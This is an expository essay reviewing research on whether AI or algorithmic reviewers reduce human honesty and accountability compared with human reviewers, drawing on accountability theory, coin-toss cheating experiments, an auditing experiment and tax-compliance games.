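# Does Replacing Human Reviewers with AI Reviewers Weaken Human Accountability?

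## What accountability to a reviewer means, and how a machine reviewer might change it

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Many kinds of work rely on it. An accountant expects an auditor to check the books, a scientist expects referees to read the manuscript, and a programmer expects a colleague to review new code before customers use it. Psychologists have run experiments on this expectation for more than fifty years. People often take more care when they expect to answer for their work, but sometimes the expectation makes their thinking worse.

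In many such settings, software now does some or all of the reviewing. An AI reviewer is a software system that judges a person's work, report or conduct. It may be a language model, a program that reads and writes text, which can comment on an argument or a piece of code. It may be a measuring system that settles a question of fact, such as the cameras that track a tennis ball. It may also be a fixed rule, such as one that rejects every expense claim above a certain amount. Whether people stay as careful and honest under these reviewers as under human ones depends on which parts of accountability remain when software replaces a human reviewer.

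### Actor, forum and chain

Mark Bovens found that people used "accountability" for almost everything good in public life, from transparency to efficiency. To establish whether European officials answered to anybody, his *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it more narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their actions. The forum, which may be a superior, a court, a journalist or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may suffer or benefit as a result. Putting records online for anyone to read is not accountability in this sense, because no particular forum has to examine them.

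Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include possible consequences for the actor. Some hold that reporting, explaining and debating are enough. Bovens thinks that without possible consequences the actor is merely supplying information. The consequences can be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, and they can come from someone other than the forum. Many audit chambers, for example, can expose waste but have no power to stop it, so they rely on parliament to press the minister, who then presses the head of the agency.

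That sequence is an oversight chain, in which each person or system checks the work of the one before and may be checked in turn. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes a three-link chain in intelligence work. A manager holds an analyst accountable for an error in an assessment, the agency head holds the manager accountable for failing to catch it, and the government holds the agency accountable for the resulting bad guidance.

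If the agency replaces the manager with an AI reviewer, the analyst submits the assessment to software, which may or may not require reasons. The agency head also loses a direct subordinate whom he or she can question, embarrass or dismiss for letting a bad assessment through. The only person left to hold accountable for the review is whoever bought, configured or supervised the software, and that person may never have seen the assessment. The replacement therefore affects both the analyst's accountability to the reviewer and the reviewer's accountability to the agency head, although most of the research looks only at the first.

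### What experiments with human audiences found

Psychologists define accountability more subjectively than Bovens does. In *An accountability account*, a review of the research on individuals, Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) treat it as a state of mind. A person believes that an audience that matters may evaluate some action, that they may have to explain it, and that rewards or sanctions depend on the evaluation. Because the evaluation need not take place, experimenters can create accountability with a few sentences of instructions, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock has done many times since the early 1980s.

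In one such experiment, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four disputed issues: affirmative action, capital punishment, a nuclear weapons freeze, and tuition fees at the University of California. The experimenters promised one group that nobody could trace their answers. Everyone else expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some knew nothing about this person's politics, while others learned that the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative. The experimenters also had some participants write down their thoughts before committing to a position on a rating scale, and others afterwards.

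Two coders then scored the written thoughts for integrative complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A one-sided statement scores 1, a text that recognises competing considerations scores 3, and one that works out how they affect each other scores 5.

Among participants who wrote before committing themselves, those who expected a listener of unknown views averaged 2.05, against 1.56 for those who answered to nobody. Tetlock calls this preemptive self-criticism, because people who cannot guess what the listener will object to go through the objections themselves. A listener with known views had much less of this effect (1.66 for the liberal, 1.76 for the conservative). Participants instead shifted their opinions toward the listener's. On a seven-point scale where higher means more liberal, they averaged 4.8 with no audience, about 5.5 before a liberal and about 4.4 before a conservative.

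Accountability had nearly the opposite effect on participants who had already taken a position. Their thoughts were simpler, with average complexity between 1.32 and 1.47 depending on the listener, against 1.64 for those who answered to nobody. They put their effort into finding reasons why they had been right, which can do harm. In an earlier experiment by Fox and Staw, which Tetlock and colleagues recount, decision makers with little job security and a sceptical board to face were the most likely to put more resources into a failing policy.

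The differences in complexity are half a point or less on a seven-point scale, and a more complex view of capital punishment isn't necessarily correct or honest. The set-up is still informative about machine reviewers because the listener was just another participant, with no power to fine anyone or give marks. Participants mainly risked losing a stranger's good opinion, and they seem to have cared about that. Accountable participants rated their nervousness at 4.30 out of 7, against 3.11 for the rest. In the group that wrote first for an unknown listener, the more socially anxious people also wrote more complex thoughts. If the effect came mainly from wanting to look sensible to another person, a machine reviewer might not give people that motive.

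Ten years later, Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the literature to find out when accountability reduces a bias, when it makes no difference and when it makes the bias worse. In Hall and colleagues' summary, people usually think harder and judge better if they learn, before making a decision, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose preferences they do not know, because they want to avoid looking foolish. If they know the audience's preferences, they often choose whatever is easiest to defend. If they learn that they are accountable only after the decision, they rationalise what they decided.

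Tetlock was blunter in an interview with Beck (2017) for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*. He told her that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement at all, and that those that do also require an audience people respect. Some of the conformity is also shallow, as people shift towards the audience's views and revert once it has gone. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* gives a broader and more favourable picture. It covers 266 experiments from 1970 to 2016 and reports many desirable effects on individual decisions and behaviour, but warns that laboratory findings do not always carry over to public administration.

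It also matters whether people must justify how they made a decision (process accountability) or how it turned out (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review chapter, covers experimental work that emphasises the benefits of process accountability, then discusses the blind spots in that work. Tetlock and Mellers give some reasons for preferring process accountability. People judged on results they do not control may hide in the consensus, cling to a forecast that has already failed, or manipulate the measure. When the food company H. J. Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year, managers shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services, which produced steady growth on paper at the company's expense. Process accountability can also go wrong when it becomes a ritual and people spend their energy on looking rigorous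 to their superiors.

These findings give some idea of which features of a machine reviewer matter, though they don't show which machines make good reviewers. A camera system that rules on whether a ball was in or out judges only the outcome of the umpire's call, not the reasons for it. Anyone can look up a fixed rule, which makes it like an audience whose views are known, so one would expect people to satisfy the rule and do no more. A language model can at least read a justification. Whether its preferences count as unknown depends on what people believe about them, and there is evidence that people tailor their answers to what they think an AI assessor will favor.

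### A simple model of what keeps people honest

The motives in this literature fall under a few headings. Hall and colleagues describe rewards and sanctions, the wish to protect one's image, and people's own values, which can make a person an audience to himself or herself. A single inequality can hold all of them. A person is careful, or honest, when

gain from slacking < pS + qM + L

Here p is the detection probability, the chance that the reviewer catches a false report or careless work, and S is the sanction that follows. q is the chance of coming under suspicion, and M is the harm from being thought badly of. Together, q and M express social image concern, the wish not to be thought badly of by whoever is watching or judging. L is the discomfort of having lied or shirked, even if nobody ever finds out.

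The distinction between p and q matters. A manager who hears that an employee's train was late for the fifth Monday in a row may be unable to prove anything but will still draw a conclusion, so the employee loses something even without a sanction. Every quantity in the inequality is also what the person believes it to be, so someone who wrongly thinks that software catches everything will behave as if it did.

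Take some invented numbers, purely as an illustration. Let the sanction S be 50, the chance of suspicion q be 0.3, the cost of a bad opinion M be 20 and the inner cost L be 3. A human reviewer catches one case in ten, so the right-hand side comes to

0.1 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 + 3 = 5 + 6 + 3 = 14.

An AI reviewer reads everything and catches three cases in ten, but nobody minds what it thinks of them. M drops to zero, and the sum is

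0.3 × 50 + 0 + 3 = 15 + 3 = 18.

The human reviewer deters people from slacking when they would gain up to 14 from it, and the AI reviewer does so for gains up to 18. With these numbers, replacing the human reviewer with the AI makes people more careful.

If there is no sanction (S = 0), it makes no difference how much the reviewer catches, because nothing follows from being caught. The human reviewer still deters gains up to 9, through embarrassment and conscience, while the AI reviewer deters gains only up to 3, through conscience alone. At S = 30, both reviewers deter gains up to 12. The AI reviewer deters more than the human when the extra detection multiplied by the sanction is larger than the lost image cost, which in this example means 0.2 × S > 6.

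The effect therefore probably varies by workplace. A more accurate reviewer may more than make up for the missing embarrassment where work can be checked and penalties are real. But where nobody can prove misconduct and good conduct depends on reputation, the same replacement should do harm. Experimenters found that cheating roughly tripled when people reported coin tosses to a machine instead of a person, which is what the model would predict in this second case.

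The model is crude in at least three ways. It treats L as fixed, but lying to someone's face may feel worse than typing a false figure into a form. If so, a machine reviewer also lowers L. The model counts M only as a deterrent, but fear of a bad opinion also keeps people from admitting mistakes they have already made. Finally, it covers how much care people take but not which way their thinking leans, so it leaves out the kind of conformity Tetlock found.

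### Whether one can answer to a machine

Setting M to zero was a contestable assumption. It holds only if people do not care what an AI reviewer concludes about them, and no person whose opinion they do care about will hear of it. Whether those conditions are met depends partly on the older question of whether a machine can be a forum or is only a tool of the people who installed it.

A machine could plausibly serve as a forum, the party to whom one gives account. Bovens (2005) allows the forum to be what he calls a virtual entity, such as God for a devout Christian, or one's own conscience. If a conscience qualifies, the forum presumably does not have to be a person. A language model can produce questions and a verdict, which covers much of what a forum does. It cannot dismiss anyone, but neither can an ombudsman, and on Bovens's account the consequences may come from someone else. The psychological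 definition, which treats accountability as a state of mind, is even easier to satisfy. By that definition, an employee who expects software to evaluate a report, and expects the evaluation to affect next year's pay, is accountable as far as behaviour goes.

The opposing view is that people cannot be accountable to a program. Johnson, an applied ethicist at the University of Virginia, argues that public debate about algorithms has focused too narrowly on the algorithms and their opacity. She sees accountability as a social practice made up of actors, forums, shared beliefs and norms. It is hard to see how a program could share a norm in this sense. It can apply a standard, as a thermostat does, but it has no stake in whether people meet that standard and cannot be disappointed in them. Hall and colleagues open their review with a line from Adam Smith, who wrote that an accountable being must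 regulate its actions "according to the good-liking of this other", and software does not like or dislike what people do. If this view is correct, the person under review answers to the employer or the regulator, which uses the AI reviewer as a tool.

Both views can be partly right, since the first concerns what people feel and the second what the relation is. What people feel matters more for predicting behaviour. In a vignette experiment in *Big Data & Society*, in which people responded to short invented scenarios, citizens saw humans as more legitimate than AI systems in the role of holding others to account. Such an opinion about who ought to judge may not change behaviour, since a driver may think that a speed camera has no business judging anyone and still slow down. But legitimacy does have a known connection with behaviour. Beck quotes a review by Tetlock on people who sense that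 an illegitimate audience is trying to influence their beliefs. They may assert their own views more vigorously or disengage from the task. Either reaction would be a poor result for a reviewing system, and p and S measure neither.

Viewing the machine as an instrument also matters in practice, because M returns in full if employees believe that a person reads every suspicion the software raises. In the example with S = 50, detection stays at 0.3, the image term is again 6, and the total is 24, which is higher than with either reviewer alone. With S = 0, the total is 9, the same as for the human reviewer. How much a machine reviewer weakens accountability may thus depend less on the machine than on whether employees believe that a person reads what it flags.

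Appointing a human supervisor does not ensure that employees have a credible reviewer. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that officials who formally oversee an AI system may end up merely ratifying its output. He reports from his own research that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and that this reliance later made them worse at noticing even obvious errors. Time pressure and productivity targets also encourage such reliance. The paper is an opinion piece about public agencies, and it discusses the overseer rather than the person under review. I infer from it that once employees work out that their supervisor approves whatever the software recommends, they have little reason to think that a human is forming an opinion of them, which is another form of M in my model.

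### Replacement comparisons and addition comparisons

Studies of AI review use two designs that are easy to confuse. A replacement comparison sets an AI reviewer against a human reviewer of the same work. An addition comparison sets AI review against no review or much less review. With the invented numbers from above, the results can differ widely. Without a reviewer, p and q are zero and only the inner cost of 3 remains. The table gives the largest gain each arrangement deters, for three sizes of sanction.

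| Sanction S | No review | AI reviewer | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 50 | 3 | 18 | 14 |

In the middle row, introducing AI review where there was none doubles deterrence from 3 to 6, while replacing a human reviewer with the same software reduces it from 10 to 6. One researcher could therefore truthfully report that AI review makes people more honest, and another that it makes them less honest, without contradicting each other. In the model, an addition comparison cannot show AI review doing harm, because the effect it measures is p times S, which is never negative. A favourable result from such a comparison therefore does not show whether a human reviewer would have done better.

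Addition comparisons are right for some decisions. If an organisation holds far more material than its staff could ever read, the realistic alternative to AI review is that the material goes unread, so what a human reviewer would have achieved is irrelevant. But it is a mistake to use such a result to justify removing existing reviewers.

Organisations that replace a human reviewer with software often change the amount of review as well. For example, an employer might have had a supervisor check one file in fifty and now have software check all of them. If conduct improves, the extra coverage may explain all of the improvement, and may even hide a decline caused by the change of reviewer. To isolate the effect of changing the reviewer, an experimenter has to tell participants that the human and the machine are equally likely to catch them. To learn what a planned replacement would do in practice,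 the experimenter should instead let each reviewer catch as much as it would in real use.

The classic experiments on accountability tested the effect of adding a human audience. Tetlock and colleagues compared people who expected a listener with people who expected none, and nobody in their experiment expected to justify an opinion to a machine.

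## Reporting coin tosses to a person or to a machine

A coin toss that nobody else sees is a convenient test of honesty. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) used it with some participants reporting to a person and others to a machine, a comparison missing from Tetlock's experiments. The economists ran two experiments with 848 people recruited through two universities in Zurich.

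The machines were simple even for 2013, when the work began. One was an online form and the other a recorded voice that prompted people for their results. Neither questioned or evaluated those results. Both most resemble a fixed rule, in this case one that paid people for every success they claimed.

### Measuring lies that nobody can see

The 468 people in the first experiment took part from home. An experimenter contacted each of them on Skype and sent a link to a short survey with instructions to toss a coin ten times and write down the results. A table showed whether heads or tails would pay 2 Swiss francs (about two US dollars) on each toss, so a participant could make up to 20 francs in about 15 minutes.

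Nobody could tell whether someone who claimed eight successes was lucky or lying. The researchers could still estimate the cheating in a whole group, because they knew what honest tossing produces. Suppose that people always report a successful toss truthfully, since lying about it would cost them money, and that they turn an unsuccessful toss into a success with probability m. Half of all tosses succeed, so the share of successes that the group reports, r, should be

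r = 0.5 + 0.5 × m, which gives m = 2r − 1.

If a group reports 60% successes, its members have misreported about 20% of their unsuccessful tosses. This cheating rate doesn't show how many people lied. It would be 20% if one person in five claimed ten successes out of ten, or if everyone lied about one failed toss in five.

### How much more people cheated with a machine

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four ways of reporting. Some called the experimenter on Skype with the video off, some typed their results to the experimenter in a chat, and others filled in the online form. The last group called an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices. The recordings gave this version a human-like feature, and the call resembled the live one except that nobody was listening. All participants answered identically worded prompts with "heads" or "tails"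 and knew in advance that there would be no follow-up questions.

| How people reported | Recipient | Successes reported | Estimated cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call, 2013 | Person | 53.5% | 7.0% |
| Chat, 2013 | Person | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Online form, 2013 | Machine | 62.0% | 24.0% |
| Call, 2014 | Person | 54.0% | 8.0% |
| Recorded voice, 2014 | Machine | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Online form, 2014 | Machine | 61.3% | 22.6% |

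The researchers' main result, that people cheat about three times as much with a machine as with a person, comes from comparing the form with the call. Over both years, the cheating rates were 23.4% on the form and 7.6% on the call. But people typed on the form and spoke on the call, so the medium differed as well as the recipient. The ratio is smaller when the medium is the same. People cheated about two and a half times as much with the recorded voice as on the live call, and about twice as much on the form as in the chat. Both differences are statistically significant, but the estimates are rough because each group had between 67 and 86 people. The 95% confidence intervals correspond to cheating rates of 11% to 29% for the recorded voice and about 1% to 15% for the live call in the same year.

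People cheated about as much with the recorded voice as with the silent form, so hearing a human voice does not seem to be enough to reduce cheating when people know that nobody is there.

The effect is modest in money terms. Ten tosses produce five failures on average. The average person misreported 1.2 of them on the form, gaining about 2.3 francs, and 0.4 on the call, gaining about 0.8 francs. Even when reporting to a machine with no risk of punishment, people reported more than three quarters of their failed tosses truthfully and gave up the money. In the model from the previous section, that honesty comes from the inner cost of lying, L, which remained when there was no human listener.

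The results for the call and the form hardly changed from one year to the next, so they are unlikely to be a fluke. However, they conflict with two earlier experiments, by Abeler and colleagues and by Conrads and Lotz, that found no significant difference in honesty between telephone and computer. Maréchal and colleagues point out that those experiments changed the medium and the human presence at the same time. But their own comparison of the form with the call also changed both, and it produced their largest difference, so the earlier null results need some other explanation.

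### Why the researchers point to social image

Nobody in the experiment could prove a lie, and there was no sanction for lying, so p and S in the model are both zero. The remaining deterrents are conscience and q × M, the harm of coming under suspicion. Less likely claims look more suspicious. Honest tossing gives eight or more successes 5.5% of the time, and six or seven 32% of the time. People who worry about how they look should therefore hesitate to claim eight successes to a human listener, but hardly hesitate to claim six.

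The reports fit this prediction. Among people who reported to a person, 8.4% claimed eight or more successes, compared with 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. Both groups claimed six or seven successes about equally often, and more often than chance would produce. On the form in 2013, 7% of participants claimed all ten successes, which happens by chance about once in a thousand tries.

The equal share of sixes and sevens is weaker evidence than it seems, because two shifts may have cancelled out. Some people who would have claimed nine to a machine may have claimed seven to a person, while others who would have claimed six to a machine may have told a person the truth. Both shifts could also occur if lying to a person feels worse, whether or not the lie looks suspicious.

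More direct evidence comes from a survey of 156 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They imagined taking part in the live call and the recorded-voice version. With the recording, they expected to feel much less as if another person were present and to care much less about what the experimenter thought of them. Both differences were about 1.5 standard deviations. Respondents also guessed how many successes participants had reported, averaging 7.3 for the recording and 5.9 for the call, compared with actual figures of 6.0 and 5.4. They correctly predicted that participants would report more successes to the recording but overestimated the difference, so people may expect others to take advantage of a machine more than they really do.

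Maréchal and colleagues also tested other explanations for the difference. The more risk-averse participants did not cheat less, as they should have if participants had feared punishment. Hardly anyone felt rushed when reporting to either a person or a machine. Anonymity cannot explain the difference either, since the experimenters knew everyone's name and email address in every condition.

People who used the form had already dealt with an experimenter who knew who they were, and a person was involved in paying them. They had some reason to think that a human would eventually see their results, yet they cheated more than people who reported to a human directly. This suggests that having a person in the background is not enough to restore the image cost M. The experiment doesn't test a stronger workplace arrangement, in which a machine picks out suspicious reports and sends them to a named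 manager.

The study in *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Cohn, Gesche and Marechal, 2018) was registered in July 2018, more than three years after the first experiment ended. The registration therefore did not commit the researchers in advance to treating claims of eight or more successes as suspicious. Their result also holds with the cut-off at seven or nine.

### Letting people choose who hears the report

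In the second experiment, 380 new participants first reported ten tosses through the online form. They then tossed the coin ten more times, wrote down the results, and chose between reporting them on the form and calling the experimenter. Almost half (49.5%) chose the form. Each additional success that people had claimed in the first round made them 3.8 percentage points more likely to choose it. Counting only successes above five, the figure is 5.9 points, so someone who had claimed ten was about 30 points more likely to choose the form than someone who had claimed five.

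Some participants who chose to report to a person still cheated. The researchers invited only a quarter of the participants to make the second report, and 88 did so. Those who had chosen the call claimed 59.7% successes, a cheating rate of about 19%, well above the 7.6% among people the researchers had assigned to the call in the first experiment. Those who had chosen the form claimed 65.9%, a cheating rate of about 32%. Maréchal and colleagues advise caution with these figures, partly because honest people stood to earn less and may have been more likely to drop out.

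They suggest that a firm could let customers report to either a person or a machine and concentrate its audits on those who choose the machine. An employer could do the same with human and AI reviewers, but most of the people it suspected would be honest. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 100 employees are inclined to cheat. Fourteen of them choose the AI reviewer, and so do 36 of the 80 honest employees, perhaps because it is quicker. Of the 50 employees who choose the AI reviewer, 72% are honest. Once employees learn that choosing the AI reviewer brings an audit, those inclined to cheat also have a reason to choose the human.

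A worse drawback of letting employees choose their reviewer is that it removes social pressure where it would do the most good, because the employees most affected by having to face a person also have the most reason to avoid it. It also makes the employer's records misleading. If staff under AI review are less honest than staff under human review, the reason may be who chose which reviewer. The employer would have to assign reviewers at random to find out whether the machine itself changed anyone's behaviour.

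### Chatbots and newer AI agents

In *Man vs. Machine*, Biener and Waeber (2020) had people report a private random draw, which determined their pay, to either a chatbot or a human. They also varied whether the recipient could demonstrate agency, roughly the capacity to act on its own initiative. People were least honest with a chatbot that could not demonstrate agency and most honest with a human who could. In *Would I lie to you?*, Biener and Waeber (2024) report that signs of agency made people more honest with humans but not with chatbots.

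This agrees with the Zurich finding that a human voice did not help. But their participants were as honest on a standard online form as in a chat with a human, whereas in Zurich the form produced twice as much cheating as the chat. Together, the results do not support a general rule that people lie more when no human is present. People may also treat a form and a chatbot differently, even though both are machines.

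Human-like features may still help in some cases. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt* that consumers behaved less unethically towards artificial agents with such features. A recorded voice that takes down ten answers is not much like a person, so a closer imitation may work better. Maréchal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a humanised robot watching over participants reduced cheating about as much as a human observer did.

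Kim and colleagues also explain the effect differently. They think people cheat an AI agent more readily because they expect to feel less guilty afterwards. In the model, that would be a drop in L as well as in M. Espartel, Rohden and Araújo reject guilt as the explanation in *No one is watching*. They attribute the effect to people's belief that the AI agent cannot judge them morally. In their pilot study and three experiments from 2026, with scenarios about an airline and a computer shop, people reported stronger intentions to behave unethically towards an AI agent than towards a human employee. Prompting people to think about being judged did not restore their restraint towards the AI agent.

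Espartel and colleagues found the strongest effect among people for whom being moral was a small part of their identity, when nobody was likely to detect the misconduct. The inequality from the previous section would predict this, because losing the image cost changes the decision only when conscience and the expected sanction are both small.

In other experiments, consumers told an AI agent more lies for material gain than they told a human, but fewer lies to make themselves look good. If people care less about how they appear to a machine, they have less reason to show off to it, and perhaps less reason to hide embarrassing facts.

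The 2026 experiments suggest that people still believe machines do not judge, as they did with the more primitive machines of 2013. However, these experiments measured what people said they would do, so participants could not earn money by lying. None of the experiments described here had people report a private draw to a current language model for real money. Such a model could reply that nine successes out of ten is unusual and ask about it, which neither Zurich machine could do. It is still an open question whether that would embarrass anyone.

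Some recent findings about dishonesty and language models concern a different situation, in which the AI carries out the dishonest act for people instead of receiving their report. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes experiments in which people cheated more when they delegated a task to a machine.

The coin-toss results apply most directly to claims that nobody can verify, such as an employee's account of how long a task took at home. The results could reverse if the claims were checked. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) raises the possibility that people think machines are better than humans at spotting false statements, in which case they might cheat less when a machine checks.

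## Reporting to an auditor who can check: human against algorithm

Marius Protte and Behnud Mir Djawadi tested that possibility at Paderborn University in Germany in December 2023. As in the coin-toss experiments, students reported a number that only they had seen, but this time an auditor could check it and cut their prize. The auditor was a person for some students and a computer program for others.

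*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* predicted that the type of auditor would affect lying, but not in which direction, because there were reasons to expect either result. Humans are barely better than chance at detecting lies and may let a liar off out of sympathy, which suggests more lying to a human auditor. But people also care about how others see them, which suggests less.

The experiment assigned 170 students to four groups, which differed in whether the auditor was the experimenter or a program and whether the students learned exactly how the audit worked. The program drew random numbers and followed a fixed rule. It could not learn or judge whether a report looked suspicious. The experimenter followed the same rule with numbered balls. The experiment therefore compares a human auditor with a replacement that was equally likely to catch a lie.

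### The urn and the two lotteries

Each student drew a card from an urn of 100 and typed its number into a computer. The students knew the numbers ran from 1 to 6, but not that 95 cards showed a 2 and each of the other numbers appeared only once. The researchers counted the remaining cards after each session to check whether anyone had drawn a different number. Only one student had, drawing a 1 and reporting it truthfully. Every report above 2 was therefore a lie, so the researchers could count individual liars, which was impossible in Zurich. They used mostly 2s instead of 1s because students who drew the worst possible card might have cheated out of annoyance.

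One randomly chosen student per session won a prize of 15 euros times the reported number, so an honest report of 2 was worth 30 euros and a report of 6 was worth 90. Everyone else received 7.50 euros. Before paying the winner, the auditor ran up to two lotteries.

In the first lottery, the auditor drew a number from 1 to 10 and checked the winner's card if that number was no higher than the report. A report of r therefore led to a check with probability r/10. If the card showed a different number, a, the auditor drew again, this time from 1 to r. The winner kept the full prize if the new number was no higher than a. Otherwise the prize fell to 7.50 euros times a, half of what the truth would have paid. For an exaggerated report, the second lottery led to punishment with probability (r − a)/r, so the overall chance of punishment was

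r/10 × (r − a)/r = (r − a)/10.

Each step of exaggeration thus added ten percentage points to the risk. Since nearly everyone held a 2, these are the figures that mattered:

| Report | Chance of punishment | Prize if not punished | Prize if punished | Expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | €30 | – | €30 |
| 3 | 10% | €45 | €15 | €42 |
| 4 | 20% | €60 | €15 | €51 |
| 5 | 30% | €75 | €15 | €57 |
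| 6 | 40% | €90 | €15 | €60 |

A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average prize, reports a 6. But each step up adds less than the one before (12, 9, 6 and then 3 euros), while the risk rises by the same amount each time, so a cautious liar might well stop earlier. For example, someone who values every doubling of the prize equally does best by reporting a 5.

In the inequality from the first section, the gain from reporting a 6 is 60 euros. The expected sanction, pS, is 0.4 × 75 = 30 euros, because a punished liar gets 15 euros instead of 90. A risk-neutral student who told the truth must have been willing to give up at least 30 euros, if they won the prize, to avoid a bad conscience and embarrassment. But only about one student in 17 won, so the expected net gain from the biggest lie was about 1.80 euros at the time of reporting.

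### What the students reported

| Auditor and rules | Students | Honest | Lied, but not to the maximum | Reported a 6 | Average exaggeration among liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, disclosed | 48 | 52.1% | 35.4% | 12.5% | 2.26 |
| Program, disclosed | 41 | 51.2% | 39.0% | 9.8% | 2.40 |
| Human, hidden | 43 | 60.5% | 18.6% | 20.9% | 3.06 |
| Program, hidden | 38 | 42.1% | 10.5% | 47.4% | 3.73 |

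When the students knew the rules, they lied to a human auditor and to an algorithm almost equally. About half lied in each group, mostly by a modest amount, and the small difference in the size of their lies was not statistically significant.

With hidden rules, 47.4% of the students reported a 6 to the program, compared with 20.9% to the human. Those who lied to the program also exaggerated more on average than those who lied to the human (p = 0.044, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time). The share who lied at all ranged from 39.5% to 57.9% across the four groups, but the differences were not significant.

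Hiding the rules also led to bigger lies with the human auditor, but somewhat fewer students lied, so the total exaggeration hardly changed. Counting honest students as zero, the average exaggeration was 1.1 with disclosed rules and 1.2 with hidden ones. With the program, it rose from 1.2 to 2.2, or about 15 euros more in false claims per student.

The groups with disclosed rules provide the cleaner test of replacement, because those students knew that the human and the program were equally likely to catch them. The chances were also equal in the hidden groups, but the students did not know that. The gap between human and program in these groups may therefore reflect embarrassment, different guesses about the risk, or both. Protte and Mir Djawadi did not ask students how likely they thought punishment was.

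When asked which kind of auditor was more prone to error, more than 80% of students in every group said humans. If that belief had determined how much they lied, students facing hidden rules would have told bigger lies to the human, but they told bigger lies to the machine. This counts against the idea that a machine's reputation for accuracy keeps people honest, at least when the machine is a simple program. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an auditor who makes more errors doesn't necessarily miss more lies.

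The experiment found no significant difference, but it could easily have missed an effect that an employer would care about. With groups of 48 and 41 students, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in the share of liars runs from about 20 percentage points lower under the program to about 22 points higher.

The result for hidden rules has a different weakness. The main test compares only the liars, 17 with the human auditor and 22 with the program. Random assignment makes the whole groups comparable, but not the liars within them, because the auditor may influence who lies. The researchers left out honest students, reasoning that they would dilute the damage done by cheating. The difference remains when all students are included (p = 0.030). Comparing how many reported a 6, 9 of 43 with the human auditor and 18 of 38 with the program, gives a p-value of about 0.01.

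The researchers chose not to preregister their hypotheses, and they ran many comparisons. For instance, the difference between human and program auditors was not significant when both kinds of rules were combined (p = 0.07). The finding that people were bolder towards a machine when the rules were hidden therefore needs replication. The evidence that hiding the program's rules had an effect is stronger, since the difference in the size of lies was twice as large relative to its spread (p < 0.0001).

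The machine condition also involved a person. When a winner's card needed checking, the program displayed an instruction to show it to the experimenter. The initial instructions did not specify who would look at the cards, so it is unclear whether students expected this. If they did, some embarrassment remained in the machine groups, and a fully automatic audit might have produced a larger gap.

### Why hidden rules might produce all-or-nothing choices

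Students in the hidden groups still knew the penalty. Anyone with a 2 who lost the second decision would get 15 euros, however large the lie. They did not know the chance of losing, or that larger exaggerations increased it.

Suppose that such a student assumes every liar faces the same chance of punishment, p. The expected prize from reporting r is then

15r × (1 − p) + 15p,

which increases with r for any p below 1. A student who is going to lie at all, and who cares about the average prize, should report a 6.

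A small lie can even earn less than the truth. If the risk of getting caught, p, is 0.6, reporting a 3 brings in 27 euros on average, compared with 30 for the truth and 45 for reporting a 6. Reporting a 3 pays more than the truth only if p is below 0.5, but reporting a 6 does so up to 0.8. People therefore report a 6 unless they think the risk is above 0.8, in which case they tell the truth. Protte and Mir Djawadi had expected this because they reasoned that uncertainty about getting caught would apply equally to all untrue reports.

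This explains why hidden rules lead to bigger lies, but not why the effect was larger with the program. Of the 17 students who lied to the human under hidden rules, 8 claimed less than a 6, compared with 4 of the 22 who lied to the program. Perhaps a 6 looked too greedy to report to a person, just as people in Zurich avoided claiming eight successes out of ten to a human listener.

Or perhaps the students expected a human to look harder at a reported 6 and overlook a 3, and expected the program to choose without regard to the number. Bigger lies would then seem riskier with a human, and moderate lies would make sense again. More than nine in ten students thought humans had more discretion. That belief did not predict how much people exaggerated, but so few disagreed with it that the data could hardly have shown an effect.

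A preprint of *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* suggests that people may see lying to a machine as a morally neutral gamble. This would also fit the results for the groups with disclosed rules, because printed odds can make reporting to a person feel like a gamble too. Liars described themselves as more willing to take risks than honest students did (6.4 against 5.5 on an 11-point scale). If this explanation is right, disclosure has a drawback that the averages don't show, since it may lead even people who report to a human to weigh what they could gain or lose by lying instead of whether lying is wrong.

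### Tax games with human and computer inspectors

Two other experiments found more evasion with machine inspectors, though one of the differences was tiny. In *Does machine interaction encourage tax compliance?* (Murakami and Taguchi, 2022), students reported incomes over 20 rounds to either another student or a computer. Everyone received a list showing the probability of an audit for each reported income. Taxpayers declared 78.1% of their income to the human and 76.1% to the computer. The gap is statistically significant in regressions that control for other factors, but at two percentage points it is close to the Paderborn result for disclosed rules. The human auditors could depart from the list and the computer could not, so uncertainty about what the human would do may explain some of the gap.

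Mutzner, Oberhauser and colleagues (2023), in *Evading the algorithm*, ran an online inspection game with 300 people. Players evaded tax more often when they believed the inspector was automated. No fixed choice is best in this game, because if inspectors always checked, nobody would evade, and if nobody evaded, checking would waste money. Players have to guess what the other side will do, so their position is closer to that of the Paderborn students with hidden rules.

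Mutzner and colleagues also described the automated inspector to participants as either a simple algorithm or a complex AI. After playing against different inspectors, people evaded less with the complex AI. Because each participant faced more than one kind of inspector, some may have guessed what the experiment was about and acted accordingly. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a modern AI reviewer would embolden people as the Paderborn program did. The preprint of *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* gives a similar caution, because people may credit an AI system with more judgment than a basic algorithm. Someone who expects the system to notice an implausible claim has a reason to keep a lie small or not to lie at all.

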